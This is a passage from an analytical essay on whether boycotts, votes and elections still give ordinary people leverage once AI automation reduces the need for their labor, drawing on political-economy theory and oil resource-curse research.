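|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 25% | 16% |
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | Impossible |

If other customers replace half the lost sales, the losses in the table halve. If households account for 5% of sales, a boycott that every household joined would cost the company less revenue than a modest boycott would if they accounted for 80%.

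A firm's direct sales to households can understate how much influence shoppers have over it. A packaging manufacturer sells nothing to households, but shoppers can refuse to buy food that comes in its packaging until the food companies change supplier. This works only while consumer companies further down the supply chain need those shoppers.

### Whether boycotts fade with wages

Kulveit and colleagues expect boycotts to weaken along with strikes, because most people pay for what they buy out of their wages. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, companies will increasingly sell to one another.

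The 70% figure overstates how much companies depend on households today, because GDP counts only final purchases. When a bakery buys flour or a bank rents computing power, GDP does not count the purchase separately, so households' share of everything companies sell is already well below 70%.

The weakest premise in the argument that boycotts will lose force is that nothing will replace wages. Retired people live largely on pensions and can boycott a beer as easily as anyone else. If many people owned shares in AI companies, dividends could pay for their shopping. Governments could also tax those companies and distribute the money, as Alaska does on a small scale with oil revenue.

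Some of these sources of income are easier to take away than others. A government can reduce a transfer in its next budget, or pay it in vouchers that only approved sellers accept. It may want to do so if the boycott targets the companies whose taxes fund the transfer. Taking people's shares would usually require a more open attack on property rights, so dividends are safer for people who own enough shares to live on. But share ownership is very unequal. If a small group of wealthy owners does most of the spending, everyone else could join a boycott and hardly affect sales.

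Boycotts could also weaken while households grow richer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people keep or even increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose households buy $70 of every $100 of final output today. If output grows tenfold while household spending doubles, they will buy $140 out of every $1,000. A boycott by a tenth of household spending would then withhold 1.4% of all final spending, compared with 7% today. A generous basic income would therefore protect people's standard of living better than their leverage over firms.

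### Whether an economy can do without mass consumers

A common objection is that companies cannot replace all their workers because nobody would be left to buy what they make. Companies buy machines to produce things, the argument goes, and most of what they produce eventually reaches a consumer. Without consumers, companies would have no reason to invest, and the economy would shrink until somebody restored people's incomes.

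The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series that compares income from AI with income from oil, argues that in the extreme case, much of the economy "could run in loops that avoid human consumers entirely." Companies would still want land, energy, computing power and robots, and could buy these from one another. States would still want to control territory, and rich owners might want to settle Mars. Companies that serve ordinary people would mostly close as their customers ran out of money.

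The essay series is right that, as a matter of accounting, an economy can sell everything it produces without wage earners as buyers. Money that companies stop paying to workers goes to owners, other suppliers or the state, and output still sells if they spend or invest it. The objection that companies need wage earners as customers is stronger if these recipients do neither. Owners who already have everything they want might hold on to the money, and companies might stop building data centers if they expected too few customers for their services. Oil states do not settle the question, because they sell to foreigners, many of whom earn wages, and the world as a whole has no foreign buyers.

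Even if companies collectively need mass consumers, no single company can keep those consumers solvent. A company's own workers buy only a tiny part of what it sells, so it gains by replacing them whatever other companies do. Supermarkets and streaming services would remain exposed to boycotts, and might lobby for a basic income so that their customers could keep buying. Shoppers would have much less leverage over a company that sells computing power to other companies or weapons to governments, although that company might have more power over their lives.

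### Reputation when households buy little

Bad publicity can hurt a company even when households are not important customers, but some of its effect depends on them indirectly, since investors may sell their shares because they expect customers to leave. Boycotts of segregated businesses in the American South worked through lost revenue, and King suggests that publicity became more important later, as companies spent heavily on their brands. A company with no household customers has less reason to build a popular brand, so there is less of a brand for bad publicity to damage. Automation also removes many of the employees who might object to working for a disgraced company.

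Boycotts may influence governments for longer than they influence any other audience. Corporations and Health's *Blacklisted Businesses* summarizes research finding that after a boycott, politicians returned more of the targeted company's donations and invited it to fewer congressional hearings, and the company won fewer government contracts. All three could happen to a company that sells only to the state. Most likely, politicians do not want voters to associate them with an unpopular company. If so, boycotts would protect people only as long as politicians needed their votes.

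### Withholding attention and data

Users of free services give companies their attention and sometimes data about themselves instead of money. The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) urges free users to delete the app too, because their conversations "still feed the machine." If AI companies need these conversations to improve their systems, people with no money to spend would still have something to withhold.

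No study has yet measured how much an AI company loses when users leave, and the company might even save money. A commenter in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a forum discussion of the campaign, points out that every free user uses computing power that OpenAI pays for. But losing free users may also make investors less confident. Investors do seem to watch the number of users, and Nolan thought ChatGPT's shrinking market share could complicate OpenAI's reported plans to go public. Free users may therefore have some leverage while a company needs to raise money on the promise of growth. That leverage would weaken once the company could support itself through sales to businesses.

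The value of a household's attention depends partly on its wages. Advertisers pay to reach people who might buy something, so the attention of a household with no money is worth little to them. Political campaigns would still pay for it if the household could vote.

The value of a person's data does not depend on income the way their spending does, since an unemployed person's conversations can be as informative as anyone else's. But one person's ordinary questions can usually replace another's, so the substitution share is close to 1 unless a very large part of the public leaves. Specialists who know things that models have not learned would be harder to replace. They would have to stop contributing before the models learned what they know, and a company might pay a few of them to keep contributing.

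## Why governments obey elections, and whether the reasons need workers

A person with no job and little money can still vote. But a vote takes nothing away from anybody, unlike a strike or a boycott. If a government loses an election and refuses to leave, its soldiers still have their weapons, its rich supporters still have their money, and the ballots themselves cannot remove it. In most democracies, losing governments leave anyway, and anyone who hopes the vote will protect people whose work has lost its value needs to know why.

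A government that loses an election has reason to go if staying would leave it worse off than losing office. Workers' threat of a general strike can help make staying the worse option, but so can crowds, judges, investors and disobedient soldiers. Political scientists and economists disagree about which of these matter most. Some of their theories explain why rulers gave ordinary people the vote and others why losers respect the result, so several may be true of the same country. To see what each theory implies for an automated economy, one can drop the assumption that anybody needs people's work and check how much of the reasoning still holds.

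### A promise that the poor could trust

In the 19th century, Western elites gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did so because they feared revolution. Introducing a reform bill in 1831, the British prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Swedish Conservatives blocked full male suffrage in 1917 and gave in a year later, after an economic crisis and a wave of labor protest.

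Frightened elites could have handed out money instead of the vote, but they could have stopped paying once the crowds went home. This is a commitment problem, in which people have little reason to trust a promise because its maker could profitably break it once the pressure is gone. The vote helps because it lets the poor set future taxes themselves. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's economics prize, also uses the commitment problem to explain why institutions that make a country poorer often survive.

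Suppose, for example, that the elite can transfer at most $1,000 a year to each poor person, because higher taxes would drive the rich into activities that nobody can tax. A revolution would succeed, but it would destroy so much that each poor person would gain only $600 a year. If people value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, a permanent transfer of $1,000 a year is worth $10,000 to each poor person, and a revolution is worth $6,000. If the elite keeps power, it will pay only in years when the poor can revolt. When they can revolt this year and have a chance q of being able to in each later year, the elite's promise of transfers is worth $1,000 + q × $9,000 to each of them.

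| Chance of a revolutionary threat in each later year | Value of the elite's promise | What prevents a revolution worth $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,900 | The vote |
| 50% | $5,500 | The vote |
| 60% | $6,400 | Payments whenever the poor can revolt |
| 90% | $9,100 | Payments whenever the poor can revolt |

The cutoff is about 56%. Poor people who can threaten the elite nearly all the time are less likely to get the vote, because they can hold the elite to its promises without it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

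The historical evidence supports the theory fairly well. In *Workers of the world, unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used revolutionary events in neighboring countries to estimate how threatened European elites felt between 1820 and 1938, and their results fit the theory. The political scientist Adam Przeworski reached a similar conclusion from worldwide data in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009). He found that poorer men mostly won the vote by threatening revolution, whereas women's suffrage seems to have followed from politicians' electoral calculations.

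Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not require the poor to work. Their only source of power in it is the ability to overthrow the government. Real elites also worried about strikes, and automation would remove that fear, but the theory would still apply if revolution remained possible.

The model assumes that every attempted revolution succeeds, an assumption that matters far more for an automated economy. If only 30% of attempts succeeded, an attempt in the example would be worth $1,800 on average, before subtracting any punishment for failure. The elite could then prevent revolution with temporary payments, even though threats arose only one year in ten, and would never have to concede the vote. Automation might also make revolution more tempting. Acemoglu and Robinson mention that skills are harder to seize than other assets, and an economy of robots and data centers would contain plenty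 to seize, if it kept running.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, object that the model does not allow the elite to co-opt some of the poor by buying off only them. A government with large revenues from AI could afford to buy off a great many people, starting with those most able to organize a revolt.

### Votes in return for taxes and soldiers

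The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who needed money and men for war had to bargain with the people who could supply them, and that rights and parliaments grew out of those bargains. The political scientist Margaret Levi put more emphasis on consent, arguing that people pay taxes and accept conscription more willingly when they think the government is keeping its side of the bargain and other citizens are doing their share. In both accounts, the vote is part of what a state gives in return for cooperation.

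States have needed huge numbers of soldiers for only a short part of their history. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies fed themselves largely from the land they crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. France first used railways significantly in war in 1859, and some states later fielded armies of a tenth of their population. After about 1970, guided weapons made such armies less useful, and they shrank. The evidence is better for railways than for missiles, because the countries that acquired missiles may have had other reasons to shrink their armies. The study measures the size of armies, not who could vote. If mass armies did help people win the vote, that help depended on military technology that has since changed.

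*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) directly tested the link between conscription and voting rights. Its data cover countries in which some men still lacked the vote and include 47 extensions of male suffrage to poorer groups. The estimated chance of an extension in a given year was 11.9% for countries with conscription that were at war, 2.3% for those with conscription in peacetime, and about 1.5% for those without conscription, in war or peace. Conscription had no similar effect on votes for women, whom states hardly ever conscripted. This makes it less likely that a general wave of reform explains the result, although the wartime estimate must rest on few cases.

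The same study found no link between conscription and the survival of democracy. Chile's army used conscripts in its 1973 coup, and Argentina had conscription throughout a series of coups. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and went on holding elections. The need for soldiers may therefore help people win the vote but do little to help them keep it.

Historian Harold James is more worried. In Project Syndicate in 2023, he argued that both world wars led governments to extend the vote because soldiers and their families had to be rewarded, and that autonomous weapons could break this link. As an example of a government avoiding this bargain without such weapons, he cited Russia, whose president, Vladimir Putin, spared the populations of Moscow and St. Petersburg by sending mercenaries, prisoners and men from remote regions to fight in Ukraine.

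Full automation weakens this theory more than any of the others. A state with autonomous weapons and revenue from AI has little reason to make concessions in return for its citizens' service. It would still have to bargain with whoever supplied the revenue, so the theory implies that the bargaining power miners and infantrymen once had would pass to the owners of AI companies.

### Elites who wanted better government

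Some elites may have extended the vote because they expected to benefit. British politicians in the early 19th century often won elections by handing out favors, and some constituencies had only about 100 voters. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a larger electorate makes this tactic too expensive.

Suppose a politician can spend $1 million on either favors or a sewer worth $500 to each resident. If 200 of the town's 1,000 voters are undecided, the politician can offer each of them $5,000 in favors, so he chooses favors and the other 800 voters get nothing. If the electorate grows to 100,000 and 20,000 of them are undecided, the favors come to only $50 each, so he chooses the sewer. Those 800 voters are therefore better off in the larger electorate, and they have enough votes to expand it.

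British cities badly needed sewers. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831–32, and life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years. As the electorate grew, local governments' share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, with much of the money going to sewers, clean water and paved roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that elites were buying off the poor. But Acemoglu and Robinson point out that taxes later rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927, and that the state introduced pensions and unemployment insurance. Lizzeri and Persico argue that the vote could have spread without the fear of revolution, though they do not deny that elites feared it.

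This theory does not depend on a threat, and mostly does not depend on workers. Cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones whether or not the poor had jobs. One motive would disappear if employers no longer needed workers, since Lizzeri and Persico suggest that industrialists may have supported reform partly to get public schools that would train their workforce. Britain's elite was also large and divided, whereas a few dozen owners of AI companies might find it easier to negotiate with one another than to reform an electoral system.

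But the theory has a bigger gap, which is that it only explains who gets to take part in elections that already matter. British politicians in 1832 already accepted that they had to win votes to enter Parliament, and the theory's argument about sewers doesn't explain why the losers stayed out.

### Votes as a count of potential fighters

In Przeworski's 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, two rival groups that could fight for control of the government toss a coin for it instead. The winner governs until the next toss. Both groups can accept this arrangement without believing in democracy if the loser does better by waiting for another toss than by starting a war, and the winner does better by risking another toss than by provoking a revolt.

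An election provides information that a coin toss cannot. If people are about equally strong and well armed, the side with more votes would probably win a war, so the result gives the losers a reason not to start one. It also gives the winners evidence that many people might resist if they took everything or canceled the next election. Przeworski calls this "flexing muscles".

Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, expresses the coin-toss argument as a formula. Let q be a party's chance of winning a fight that would settle who rules for good, and let α be the fraction of the value of governing that the fight would destroy. If p is the party's chance of winning each election, both sides prefer elections to fighting as long as p lies between (1 − α)q and (1 − α)q + α. If a fight would destroy 30% of the value, the formula gives these ranges:

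| Party's chance of winning a fight | Chance of winning each election at which both sides accept elections |
|---|---|
| 50% | 35–65% |
| 70% | 49–79% |
| 90% | 63–93% |
| 99% | 69–99% |

A party that expects to win 40% of elections accepts them when the two sides are evenly matched in force. Once its chance of winning a fight exceeds about 57%, it would rather fight, even if its voters and policies haven't changed.

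Przeworski concedes that votes no longer predict who would win a war once fighting becomes "professionalized and technical", which happened long before AI. A few trained pilots could defeat a much larger number of voters with rifles, yet elections have survived for decades in countries with professional air forces. Either votes matter for reasons other than showing how many people would fight for each side, or pilots have been reluctant to bomb their fellow citizens.

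People's work affects the formula mainly through α. Civil war ruins an economy partly because workers flee, fight or die. If machines kept producing, a war might destroy only 10% of the value of governing, and two evenly matched parties would accept elections only if each expected to win between 45% and 55% of them. But power lines and data centers are easy to damage, so a war in an automated economy might destroy more.

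Even if governments needed no workers or human soldiers, elections could still serve as a truce between groups that each control part of the armed forces. Voters would decide which group governed, although they could not fight for any of them. But Fearon asks why such groups would involve voters at all. They could avoid a campaign by tossing a coin or agreeing to divide the spoils.

### Elections as a signal to resist

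Fearon's own explanation is that elections help people resist together. He builds on *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997), which treats keeping rulers within their limits as a coordination problem. Citizens can punish a ruler who breaks the rules only if enough of them act at once, and each hesitates to act alone.

Suppose a ruler will fall if 40 of a country's 100 towns revolt. The ruler robs 60 towns, but each knows only about its own losses, so none revolts. If all 60 vote against the ruler in an election, they learn that there are enough of them to succeed. A known election date also helps, because everybody notices at the same time if the ruler cancels the vote.

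Elections also reduce the number of unnecessary revolts. People often cannot tell whether they are poor because the government stole from them or because the harvest failed. If revolt were their only means of control, they would sometimes have to overthrow an honest ruler to deter others from stealing. With elections, they can vote the government out when times are bad and revolt only if it refuses to go.

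Some evidence fits this account. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a study of international election observers, finds that protests after an election are more likely and last longer when observers have criticized it. The observers' reports may help people coordinate, as the study argues. But observers presumably criticize the worst elections most often, and those would have angered people anyway.

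In Fearon's model, the ruler starts each period with a fixed sum of money to share out or keep, and the sum does not shrink if citizens stop working. The same model could therefore describe a government that lived on AI revenue. People's usefulness affects how many protesters are needed to remove the ruler, a number the model takes as given. It may take 40 towns out of 100 because their revolt would stop production, or because soldiers would refuse to fire on that many people. If machines replaced both the workers and the soldiers, even all 100 towns might not be enough. People would still learn from an election that they were in the majority, but they could do little with the information.

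### Law, habit and belief

Governments may also leave office because they think they should, or because nobody around them can imagine doing anything else. In his 1999 essay, Przeworski doubted that people feel bound by the results of elections they took part in, and he knew of no evidence that taking part makes them comply. But in the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Professor Przeworski*, he calls the possibility of choosing who governs "an extraordinarily strong value to which people adhere." These statements are compatible, because people may feel no duty to obey a government they voted against and still be furious if somebody takes away their chance to replace it.

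Fearon, too, allows that people may protest because they have absorbed democratic norms, though he notes that liberal thinkers since Locke have not wanted to rely on virtuous rulers. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that Enlightenment ideas explain why poor men gained the vote, since the works of Rousseau and Paine circulated across Europe long before Sweden and Germany became democracies. But they do credit changing attitudes for the enfranchisement of British women, who won the vote in 1918 and 1928 without posing a serious threat of revolution. *Conquered or Granted?* instead attributes women's suffrage to electoral calculation. On either account, women, about half of all adults, gained the vote without being able to threaten much.

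Law can restrain a ruler even if few people revere it. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn 2013) argues that laws help officials predict what other officials will do. An official ordered to violate somebody's rights has to guess whether colleagues will comply, because refusing alone is dangerous but refusing is much safer if everybody does it. A well-known law gives all of them the same idea of which orders are illegitimate, so each has more reason to expect the others to refuse. A court ruling that the government has lost an election could work the same way on clerks, police chiefs and generals.

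None of this depends on anyone's work in a factory or an office outside government, but it does depend on human officials who can refuse orders, and automating government could remove them. Beliefs may change more slowly than economies, so people who grew up with elections would probably go on expecting them for years after their work lost its value, though their grandchildren might not.

### Whether the vote outlives the threat that won it

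Even if ordinary people won the vote because elites feared them or needed them as soldiers, they might keep it after those reasons disappeared. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. They argue that once people have the vote and have formed parties, excluding them again is hard. Thousands of politicians then owe their careers to elections, and a group that helps disenfranchise its opponents has to worry that it will be next.

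The assumption matters because the vote solves the commitment problem only if it lasts. In the earlier example, the vote was worth $10,000 to each poor person and a revolution was worth $6,000. If the elite has more than roughly a 7% chance in each later year of abolishing the vote for good and ending the transfers, the vote becomes worth less than $6,000, and the poor would rather revolt while they can.

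Rulers have taken back the vote after granting it. France gave all men the vote after its revolution of 1848. A law of 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the next year. Governments can also leave the vote in place but limit the powers of the parliament it elects. All German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but their parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy.

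The American South shows that being needed as a worker may not protect a person's vote. After the Civil War, Black men voted in large numbers while federal troops protected them. After the last troops withdrew in 1877, white Southerners drove most Black men out of politics through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests. Landowners still depended on Black labor, and they used debt and the law to keep it cheap. Being needed gives workers leverage only if they can organize and survive refusing to work.

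The argument that institutions would decay is that something has to deter governments from breaking them. Courts have no armies, and a party's members can defend an election only if they can punish whoever ignores it. A government that no longer feared strikes or mutinies might respect the next few elections out of habit, but it takes only one government to end them. If the chance of this is 0.1% a year, elections have a 95% chance of lasting 50 years, which falls to 36% if the yearly chance rises to 2%. Almost nobody would notice the higher risk in the first few years.

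Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments under revolutionary pressure tend to become more authoritarian if their revenue requires little labor, which is some evidence for democratic decay. The evidence on wealth is more encouraging. According to Przeworski's 1999 essay, no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above Argentina's in 1976 ($6,055 in 1985 prices). AI could make countries much richer than that. But most of the rich democracies in his data also needed large numbers of skilled workers, so it is hard to know whether wealth or the need for workers protected them.

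Institutions seem likely to protect the vote for a while after the original threat has gone, perhaps for decades. The evidence that they would do so indefinitely is much weaker.

### Retired people

The political influence of retired people is hard to explain if influence depends on work. They cannot strike, few of them could fight, and their pensions and medical care cost the state a great deal. But they vote at higher rates than the young, and politicians go to great lengths to please them. In 2011, for example, Britain adopted a rule that raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%.

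The usual reply is that workers and soldiers protect pensioners' votes. A government that ignored the votes of the old would be ignoring an election in which everybody else voted too, so it would also face the other voters. Workers also expect to need pensions themselves, and many would have to support their parents without them. When the French government tried to change railway workers' pensions in 1995, the workers stopped the trains for weeks until it backed down.

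If this reply is right, pensioners should lose influence when workers do. American strikes collapsed between 1970 and 2000, but Social Security remained one of the hardest programs for politicians to cut. This is evidence against the idea that actual strikes protect pensioners. But the possibility of a general strike could still have protected them, as could soldiers who would refuse to help a government that had canceled an election, because employers still needed workers and armies still needed soldiers in 2000.

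Retired people also have advantages that permanently unemployed people might lack. Many own homes and shares, and they can say they paid for their pensions while they worked. They are a minority that a larger working population can support. If nearly everyone lived on payments from the state, no party could win an election without the recipients' votes. This would help them only if parties still had to win elections.

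Pensioners show that a person can have political influence without being productive. But they have always lived among people whose work and military service the state needed, so their example doesn't establish whether a whole population could have influence without being productive.

### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in the November 2026 midterms, in which AI was a newly prominent issue. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favoring AI safety did well.

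The election shows that voters can still make politicians pay attention to AI, as all the theories would have predicted. Employers still needed workers, the tax system depended heavily on wages, and the army was made up of people. A government that ignored the result would have risked strikes, lost revenue and disobedience all at once, so nobody can tell which of these risks mattered, or whether politicians were simply following the law. The president also kept his office, so the losers did not have to hand over command of the armed forces. A better test would be a government that loses an election when it can pay its bills without its citizens' work, and the countries that have come closest to that position rely on oil revenue.

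## Elections in states that live on oil and other rents

An oil industry can fund a government while employing very few of its citizens. If a barrel costs $10 to produce and sells for $70, economists call the remaining $60 a rent, meaning income from controlling something scarce. A rentier state is funded mainly by rents rather than by taxes on its population's work.

The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970, when he applied it to states that receive large rents from abroad. In 1987, Hazem Beblawi added that the rents must go directly to the state and that only a small part of the population helps to earn them. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the subject with Beblawi, contrasted states that hand out income with states that live off domestic production. Beblawi's version is closest to an automated economy, where a government would also collect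 money that most people had no part in earning.

### How oil money might protect a ruler

The best-known explanation is that a government funded by oil doesn't have to make the bargain Tilly described, in which rulers grant rights in return for taxes. Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year and a tenth of its taxpayers stop paying. If taxes supply $9 billion of the budget, the government loses $900 million and may have to negotiate with them. If oil supplies $8 billion and taxes only $2 billion, it loses $200 million and can probably ignore them.

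Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, drew this and several other explanations from case studies of oil states. Governments can use oil money to buy off possible opponents with cash, jobs or services. Mexico's oil boom of the 1970s, for example, seems to have helped prop up one-party rule. Governments can also use the money to keep business associations and other groups dependent on the state, so nobody has an independent base from which to organize.

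Oil money also pays for repression. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. Citizens of such a country may want democracy as much as people elsewhere, but they face a better-armed government.

Ross's last explanation is that oil may make a country rich without creating many specialized jobs. In most countries, economic growth moves people into such jobs, and their skills give them bargaining power against elites.

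A field experiment by Laura Paler with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, described in Ross (2015), *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, supports the explanation based on taxes. Villagers monitored their officials more closely when the experiment emphasized taxation, but not when it emphasized windfall income. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that this logic fits the Middle East, where heavy taxes had provoked many revolts but no demands for democracy. Paler's result and Waterbury's doubt may both be right, because people can monitor a village official closely even if they cannot replace a national ruler.

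In a 2001 paper, Ross tested the overall link by comparing 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He estimated that a country with fuel exports worth 46% of GDP, like Kuwait, would score about 1.6 points lower five years later than a similar country with none. He noted in a footnote that the result was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time, so some permanent difference between oil states and other countries could have explained it. Later studies with better data did find an effect using such methods.

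### Keeping dictators in power and bringing down democracies

The political resource curse is the disputed claim that resource income makes governments less democratic or less accountable. People often use the phrase without specifying whether they mean that oil keeps dictators in power or that it destroys existing democracies. Automation will first reach countries that mostly hold free elections, so evidence about dictatorships may be of little use to citizens there.

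Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, tested the two claims together. They classified 166 countries as democratic or autocratic in each year between 1816 and 2006, and estimated how income from oil, gas, coal and metals affected a country's chance of being a democracy the following year. Among autocracies, more resource income went with a lower chance:

| Increase in resource income as a share of GDP | Fall in the chance of democracy, starting from a 5% share | Fall in the chance of democracy, starting from a 25% share |
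|---|---|---|
| By a tenth | 3% | 12% |
| Doubling | 24% | 72% |

These are relative changes, so a 24% fall lowers a 5% chance of democracy to 3.8%. Lasting increases in resource income reduce the chance more because their effects accumulate. If an autocracy's resource income rises permanently from 5% to 6.25% of GDP, its chance of being a democracy ten years later falls by about 32%.

In countries that were already democracies, resource income had no appreciable effect on the chance of remaining one. Wiens and colleagues suggest that citizens who have working institutions before the oil money arrives can use them to control how the government spends it. But every country whose resource income averaged at least 25% of GDP was an autocracy, so the estimate for highly dependent democracies extrapolates from countries such as Norway, whose average was between 3% and 8%.

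Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, reached a similar result with a method that better separates cause from effect. For each of 131 countries, they tracked the world price of its main export from 1962 to 2009. Few governments can influence that price, so a political change that follows a price rise is unlikely to have caused it. Price rises had no effect on democracies and almost none on entrenched autocracies such as Saudi Arabia, which could hardly become more autocratic, but they made moderately autocratic governments harsher. In 2002, for example, after oil prices had doubled in three years, Kazakhstan's president imposed strict new rules on political parties, and the number of legal parties fell from 19 to 8.

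Caselli and Tesei's theory offers a less reassuring explanation for why democracies did not change. In their model, resource income makes office more valuable, and rulers spend money to protect their hold on it only if it is valuable enough. For example, if subverting elections would cost a governing party $5 billion in bribes and risk, and staying in office is worth $2 billion to it, a windfall that raises the value of office to $3 billion changes nothing. A windfall that raises it to $6 billion gives the party a reason to subvert elections. On this theory, the windfalls that democracies have received so far may have been too small, and revenue from an automated economy could be much larger.

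The wider research on democracies is mixed. Ross's 2015 review cites some studies in which oil makes democracies more stable, others in which it has no effect, and a few in which it stabilizes rich democracies but helps break down accountability in poor ones. The evidence that oil protects autocracies is much more consistent, though it also faces serious objections.

### Whether oil is really the cause

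In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published the most prominent challenge to the idea that oil hinders democracy. They followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no sign that increases in oil income led to less democracy. They concluded that earlier studies had blamed oil for differences between countries that had other causes.

Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the curse began only around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry and collected the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's models with a variable marking the years after 1980, the null result disappeared. They also objected that a brief rise in income is a poor test of whether decades of high income keep a dictator in power.

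I find the reply fairly persuasive, because nationalization is a good reason to expect a change at about that date. But much else changed in those years. Democracy spread through Latin America and then eastern Europe, where most countries had little oil, and that alone would make oil states look unusually resistant to democracy. The 2015 review that favors the reply shares an author with it, though the review reports that a separate team also found that oil wealth deterred transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979.

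Most of these studies measured how much oil a country produced, but the theory is about where its government gets its revenue. In *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal tested the theory directly by rerunning the most convincing earlier methods on a new and better dataset of government revenue. They found support for a political resource curse. According to Ross, the link in their results was stronger over long periods than from one year to the next. That fits the idea that rulers need time to build a system of jobs and subsidies that keeps people loyal.

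Better revenue data cannot correct for missing countries. In 2021, Benjamin Smith and David Waldner argued that the evidence has survivorship bias because the data include only the states that lasted. Their argument, which Poliscidata's *Correcting the Resource Curse* summarizes, draws on the history of the Arabian Peninsula. If oil helped small monarchies there become independent states, the data contain oil-rich autocracies that would not otherwise exist. Poorer sheikhdoms that larger neighbors absorbed are missing. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, the standard estimates of oil's effect on the survival of autocracies vanish.

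Pooling many studies does not answer this objection, because pooling does not remove an error the studies share. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy, but most of those estimates probably used the same list of surviving countries. The objection is weaker against studies that follow one country through changes in its income.

Latin America poses a different problem for the theory. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbors, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratize if they had oil. In Dunning's explanation, rich elites in very unequal countries resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them. If oil can pay for schools and pensions, the elites have less to fear, so oil lowers C, the cost of conceding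 in the leverage condition.

### What happens when oil production declines

If oil income makes rulers less accountable, they should become more accountable as that income falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Relative to the general trend among these countries, democracy scores were flat before the peak and started to rise straight after it. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic than that trend and their own past would predict.

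The average gain was about 9 points on a 100-point scale after 15 years. It was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980 and about 20 for the largest producers among them, although that last group contains only six countries. Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP in the decade after the peak. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, while repression stayed level for ten years and then declined.

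The figure of 33 out of 36 is less dramatic than it sounds. The sample includes Denmark, Norway and Britain, which had little room to improve, as well as Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which did not become democracies. Countries whose oil production peaked after 1980 had been falling behind countries without oil, and then stopped falling behind. Political upheaval could also have both cut oil production and changed the government. Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries where this might have happened, and their result held when they excluded those countries.

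Even so, the study is some of the best evidence that people's influence can recover when a government needs them again. It does not show what causes the recovery. A government that loses oil revenue has to collect more taxes, but it also has less money for subsidies, salaries and soldiers. Only the need for taxes would give citizens something to withhold, and smaller subsidies might just make them angrier.

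### Oil royalties and Brazilian mayors

Brazil has come close to handing out money at random, which would be the safest way to learn how windfalls affect elections. A 1997 law distributes royalties from offshore oil among municipalities by a formula based on their coastline, population and the world oil price. The wells are far out at sea and employ almost nobody in most of the places that receive the money, so mayors get revenue that neither they nor their voters had to earn.

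*Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) covers elections in 939 municipalities from 2000 to 2012, in which mayors won re-election about 30% of the time. A large increase in royalties, of one standard deviation, raised that rate by about 6.5 percentage points in municipalities with weak institutions but had no detectable effect where institutions were strong. In the weaker municipalities, mayors who received more money hired more staff and spent more on administration and on their campaigns, and turnout was higher. Bhavnani and colleagues interpret this as patronage, in which politicians trade jobs and favors for votes.

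The study measured the strength of institutions by the share of local GDP that a municipality collected in taxes before the windfall. A town that collects a lot of tax may have competent auditors and an alert council, as the study assumes, but it also depends more on its taxpayers. The result could therefore mean that either strong institutions or dependence on taxpayers protects democracy. A second measure, the number of local councils supervising education, security and planning, gave a result in the same direction and fits the institutional explanation better. However, that test covered only two elections, and the oil money may itself have influenced which councils existed.

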